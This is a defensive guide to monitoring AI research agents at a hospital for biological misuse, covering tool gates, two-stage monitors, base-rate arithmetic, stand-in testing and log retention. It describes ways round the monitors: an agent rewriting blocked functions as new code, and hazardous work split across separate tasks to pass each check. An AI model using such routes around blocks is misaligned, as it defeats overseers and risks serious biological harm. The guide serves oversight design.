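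Fixed checks should come first. They can find a dataset from another project, a combination of tools marked for review in the inventory, or a download a hundred times larger than the job should need. A language model can then read the assigned task and the list of calls, and judge whether the current action fits. The table lists suggested responses to what these checks find.

| What happens in the run | Response |
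|---|---|
| The agent calls a tool or dataset outside the permission | Block the call and let the rest of the task continue |
| A call would complete a combination marked for review | Pause before the call |
| After a block, the agent writes code that does a similar job | Pause before the code runs |
| The agent downloads far more records than the task needs | Pause the download |
| The agent asks for wider access | Send the request to a person and continue without it |
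| The searches move to a different subject | Log it, and pause only if a sensitive tool comes next |

The last row is lenient because research often changes direction. An agent working on lactase may find a similar enzyme that tolerates heat better, and a good agent would follow it up. Pausing the agent at every such change would mostly interrupt interesting work. A person should review a change of subject when it comes with a call to a design tool or a restricted dataset.

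A pause holds the agent's next call and saves its work so far. The reviewer gets the assigned task, the permission and the sequence of calls, and can let the task continue, narrow it or end it. The harness also has to pause any sub-agents working on the same task, or one of them may carry out the step under review.

Refused requests need separate treatment. Pramod and colleagues made versions of harmful runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, and most monitor models flagged between 28% and 48% of them, even when told to judge actions. In a hospital, these flags would fill the queue with requests that the agent had already refused. The harness can mark these requests as refusals and send them to whoever compares refusals with permissions.

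Some misuse is visible only over a longer period. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts, so a provider cannot find it by analysing each interaction and then discarding the data. The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale, because a person who runs the paper, the dataset and the script as three separate tasks would pass every check on individual tasks. It should therefore also review each project and each user over several weeks.

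### Why most alarms will be false

Hazardous calls are rare, which largely determines what a monitor can do. For example, an organisation's agents might make one million calls a month, 20 of them hazardous. Its monitor first applies a screening rule that flags 90% of hazardous calls and 1% of all others. A second check examines the flagged calls and keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

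| | Hazardous calls | Other calls | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All calls in the month | 20 | 999,980 | |
| Flagged by the screening rule | 18 | About 10,000 | 1 in 560 |
| Left after the second check | About 16 | About 200 | 1 in 13 |

In a month with a million calls, 20 of them hazardous, a rule with 90% detection and 1% false alarms would flag about 18 hazardous calls and 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewing each flag for five minutes would take about 835 hours, the work of roughly five full-time people. The second check reduces the flags to about 216. A reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each and finish in 54 hours, about a third of one person's month.

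The second check misses about two more hazardous calls, which brings the monitor's total to four of the 20. That tradeoff is reasonable, since five exhausted reviewers would almost certainly miss more than two. The misses may also do less damage than the total suggests. If one project makes five of the hazardous calls, catching any one of them is enough to bring the project to a reviewer. However, similar calls tend to get past a check for the same reason, so the monitor could miss all five.

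The figures are also a reason not to block calls automatically on suspicion. If the screening rule blocked every call it flagged, it would stop about 555 legitimate calls for each hazardous one. Even after the second check, automatic blocking would stop about 12. A flag should lead to a review, which has to come before the call if the call can't be undone, as with an order or a restricted dataset. For most other calls, the agent can carry on while somebody reviews the flag. Automatic blocks are still right for fixed rules, such as a required permission, because a call without that permission breaks the policy whether or not it is hazardous.

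The 20 hazardous calls are an assumption. The true number is unknown and is probably zero for most hospitals in most months, which would make every flag in those months false. Smaller organisations would have fewer flags to review. At a laboratory whose agents make 20,000 calls a month, the same screening rule would flag about 200, and four would remain after the second check, few enough for a senior scientist to read.

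Snowflake's *Dangerous Activity Detection for AI Agent Trajectories* describes how the data company screens about 18,000 runs of its own agents each day. A small, cheap model picks out runs that may be dangerous, and a more capable model then assesses them using context such as the user's role and authority. The system flags fewer than 0.2% of runs, or at most about 36 a day.

Context made a large difference in Snowflake's trials. In about 6,000 sessions by security testers, the system found potentially risky activity by every tester, but it raised no alerts once it took into account what they had permission to attack. In about 12,000 runs by ordinary engineers, it flagged three people. One alert was correct, because an agent had shut down a process for everyone in a shared workspace. The other two were false alarms caused by normal software work that resembled a network scan. These results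 come from the vendor's own account, which covers biological threats in principle but describes no biological cases and gives no detection rate. It therefore supports the two-stage design more than it shows how well such a system would find CBRN misuse.

### A test plan

The hospital needs to test its policy without using anything hazardous. This is fairly easy for most of the policy, because the gate checks labels, names and permissions. An engineer can fill a dummy dataset with random numbers, give it the same restricted label as the real virus dataset, and see whether an agent without permission can open it. The engineer can also use a dummy ordering page to check whether every order reaches a reviewer.

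Stand-ins can also test the monitoring of sequences of tool calls. The hospital could declare a harmless family of enzymes, such as those in milk, off limits during the test. It would then give an agent a job in which a paper, a dataset and a script, each permitted separately, together provide a design for an enzyme in that family. If the monitor doesn't pause the job, the hospital has found a gap. The test doesn't show whether the monitor would detect a real hazard.

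For every job that the policy should stop, the test set should include a similar one that it should allow, preferably using the same tools in the same order. Otherwise a policy that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The hospital should also adjust its settings on one group of jobs and report results on another. When Pramod and colleagues chose the alarm threshold on separate runs instead of the ones they were scoring, the share of divided requests flagged in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

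Replaying recorded calls is the easiest test to repeat because it needs no language model and no dangerous prompt. In their replays, Sigdel and Baral made 20% of the eligible calls unsafe, and they fixed the random choices in advance so that anyone repeating the test would get the same altered calls. But a recorded agent can't react to a block, so the hospital should also run part of the test set with a live agent to see whether it gives up, asks for help or tries another tool. When a fifth of the eligible calls are unsafe, a far larger share of the flags will be correct than in ordinary use, so the hospital has to redo the base-rate arithmetic for ordinary use before it plans staffing.

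The hospital should repeat the replay and a short live test once a month and after every change of model, tool or policy, because results can shift, as BioTIER's refusal scores did. If a new version fails, the hospital should keep using the old one until somebody understands why.

Only specialists should test whether the safeguards recognise material that really is hazardous. Outside experts who already work with such material can test a copy of the gate in their own secure environment and return only the failure rates and a general description of what went wrong. Anthropic and the US nuclear agency divided their work on a classifier in a similar way. A small hospital probably can't arrange this alone, but it can ask its model provider for the results of such tests and, if there are none, treat that as a reason to tighten the agent's permissions.

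A small number of tests can't show that the miss rate is very low. If the gate stops all 50 stand-ins, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%. With 300 tests and no misses, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

### What to report

Four measures cover most of what a manager needs to know. The figures below are invented for the hospital.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Example |
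|---|---|---|
| Misses | Stand-in calls that got through, out of all that should have been stopped | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| False blocks | Legitimate calls stopped, out of all legitimate calls | 40 of 20,000 (0.2%) |
| Review time | Typical wait for a decision, and the wait for the slowest tenth | 35 minutes, and over 6 hours |
| Legitimate tasks completed | Share of the harmless test jobs finished with the policy on, and with it off | 91%, compared with 95% |

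The hospital can measure the share of hazardous calls the policy misses only in tests, because nobody knows how many get through in ordinary use. A person reading a random sample of unflagged calls may find a few, but when only 20 calls in a million are hazardous, the sample will almost always contain none.

Reporting completed tasks alongside false blocks is important because a task contains many calls. If the gate wrongly blocks 1% of calls, about 18% of tasks with 20 calls will have at least one call wrongly blocked. In Sigdel and Baral's experiment, the two strictest policies wrongly blocked only 6.7% of harmless calls but sharply reduced task completion. Limits on calls and retries may explain part of that drop, but a manager who saw only the 6.7% figure would have thought the policies did little to disrupt harmless work.

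It is best to report the share of hazards caught and the share of flags that are right separately, rather than as a single score. Pramod and colleagues decided against F1, a common score that combines the two, because it depends on how common harmful runs are in the test. The two shares can also differ widely. Sigdel and Baral's detector for leaked passwords found 87.5% of the secrets the researchers had planted, but only about one in six of its detections was correct.

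### Signs that a policy is failing

A policy may become useless within months, and the monthly figures won't always show it. A rise in exceptions is often the earliest sign. If the hospital grants more of them every month, the rules no longer fit the work, and eventually most of the work will be done under exceptions. Somebody should review the exceptions as a group and either turn the common ones into permissions or find out why so many people suddenly need a Locked tool.

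An engineer can also look for tools missing from the inventory by comparing it with the harness's configuration and with the outside services that the hospital's computers contact. One missing tool may be an oversight, but several in one department suggest that the approval process is too slow and people have stopped using it. If use of the agent falls while research carries on as usual, the cause may be the same.

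The hospital can also use the log to count how often the agent gets a similar result in another way soon after a block. In each case, either the block achieved nothing and the hospital may as well remove it, or another tool needs the same rule.

Reviewers who approve everything may have stopped reading the requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals may create an illusion of oversight when people passively click through them. The hospital can check by adding to the queue a few stand-in requests that a careful reviewer would reject. It should tell reviewers beforehand that such tests occur, because that is fairer and because people read more closely when they know. If a monitor has raised no flags for three months, either there was nothing to flag or the monitor stopped working, and one planted call will usually show which.

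### Privacy and how long to keep the log

Logs used to detect hazardous projects can also expose unpublished discoveries, patients' details or how slowly someone works. The Forum lists monitoring that protects privacy as an open research problem. Homeland Security Newswire calls for limiting how long monitoring data is kept and controlling who can access it.

The main AI companies have faced the same difficulty with their customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, for which it keeps prompts and outputs for at least 30 days by default. Some eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models without retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which covers organisations that previously had no retention, automated systems examine the data and no employee can read it by default.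 If a system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers may look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also giving customers more control over the records. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities, and send any flags to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The customer sees the full alert and can share more if it wants to appeal.

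These arrangements suit a hospital, which has strong reasons to keep patient data on its own systems. However, the customer now has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A more serious weakness is that a customer's staff may be good at catching a rogue employee but are poorly placed to catch misuse that the institution itself supports. Some of the accounts that Anthropic closed may have involved such misuse. OpenAI's limited signal at least leaves the provider able to act in these cases.

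In keeping its own log, the hospital has to balance privacy against the need to detect projects that take months. It might keep arguments and scripts for 90 days, and the bare list of tools and decisions for a year. These periods are a judgement, and no published evidence appears to favour them over others. The hospital would keep records of an open investigation until the case closes. It can also remove patients' names before the monitor reads anything, as Snowflake does with access keys and user identities. Staff should know what the log contains, who can read it and that managers may not use it to assess their work.

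### Reporting a serious case

A case becomes serious when a person has read the whole sequence, compared it with the permission, asked the user about it where that is safe, and still cannot find an innocent explanation. The hospital should name in advance the people who will make that decision, such as the biosafety officer, the head of security and a lawyer.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against treating incident response, incident reporting and information sharing as the same thing. For the hospital, response means suspending the task and the user's permissions, saving the log and stopping any undelivered order. This can't wait for agreement on what happened. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body. If people may be in immediate danger, the hospital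 should call the police or the responsible national authority straight away. Existing duties to report a missing sample or radioactive source apply whether or not an agent was involved.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A hospital is not a party to the agreement, so its most likely way to warn others is through its model provider. Near misses are also worth sharing, such as a DNA order that got past the gate before the supplier refused it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the main choices in designing an incident reporting system, along with voluntary channels and the threshold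 for compulsory reporting.

As with account closures, any report should separate what the log shows from suspicions about the user's purpose, and include the user's explanation.
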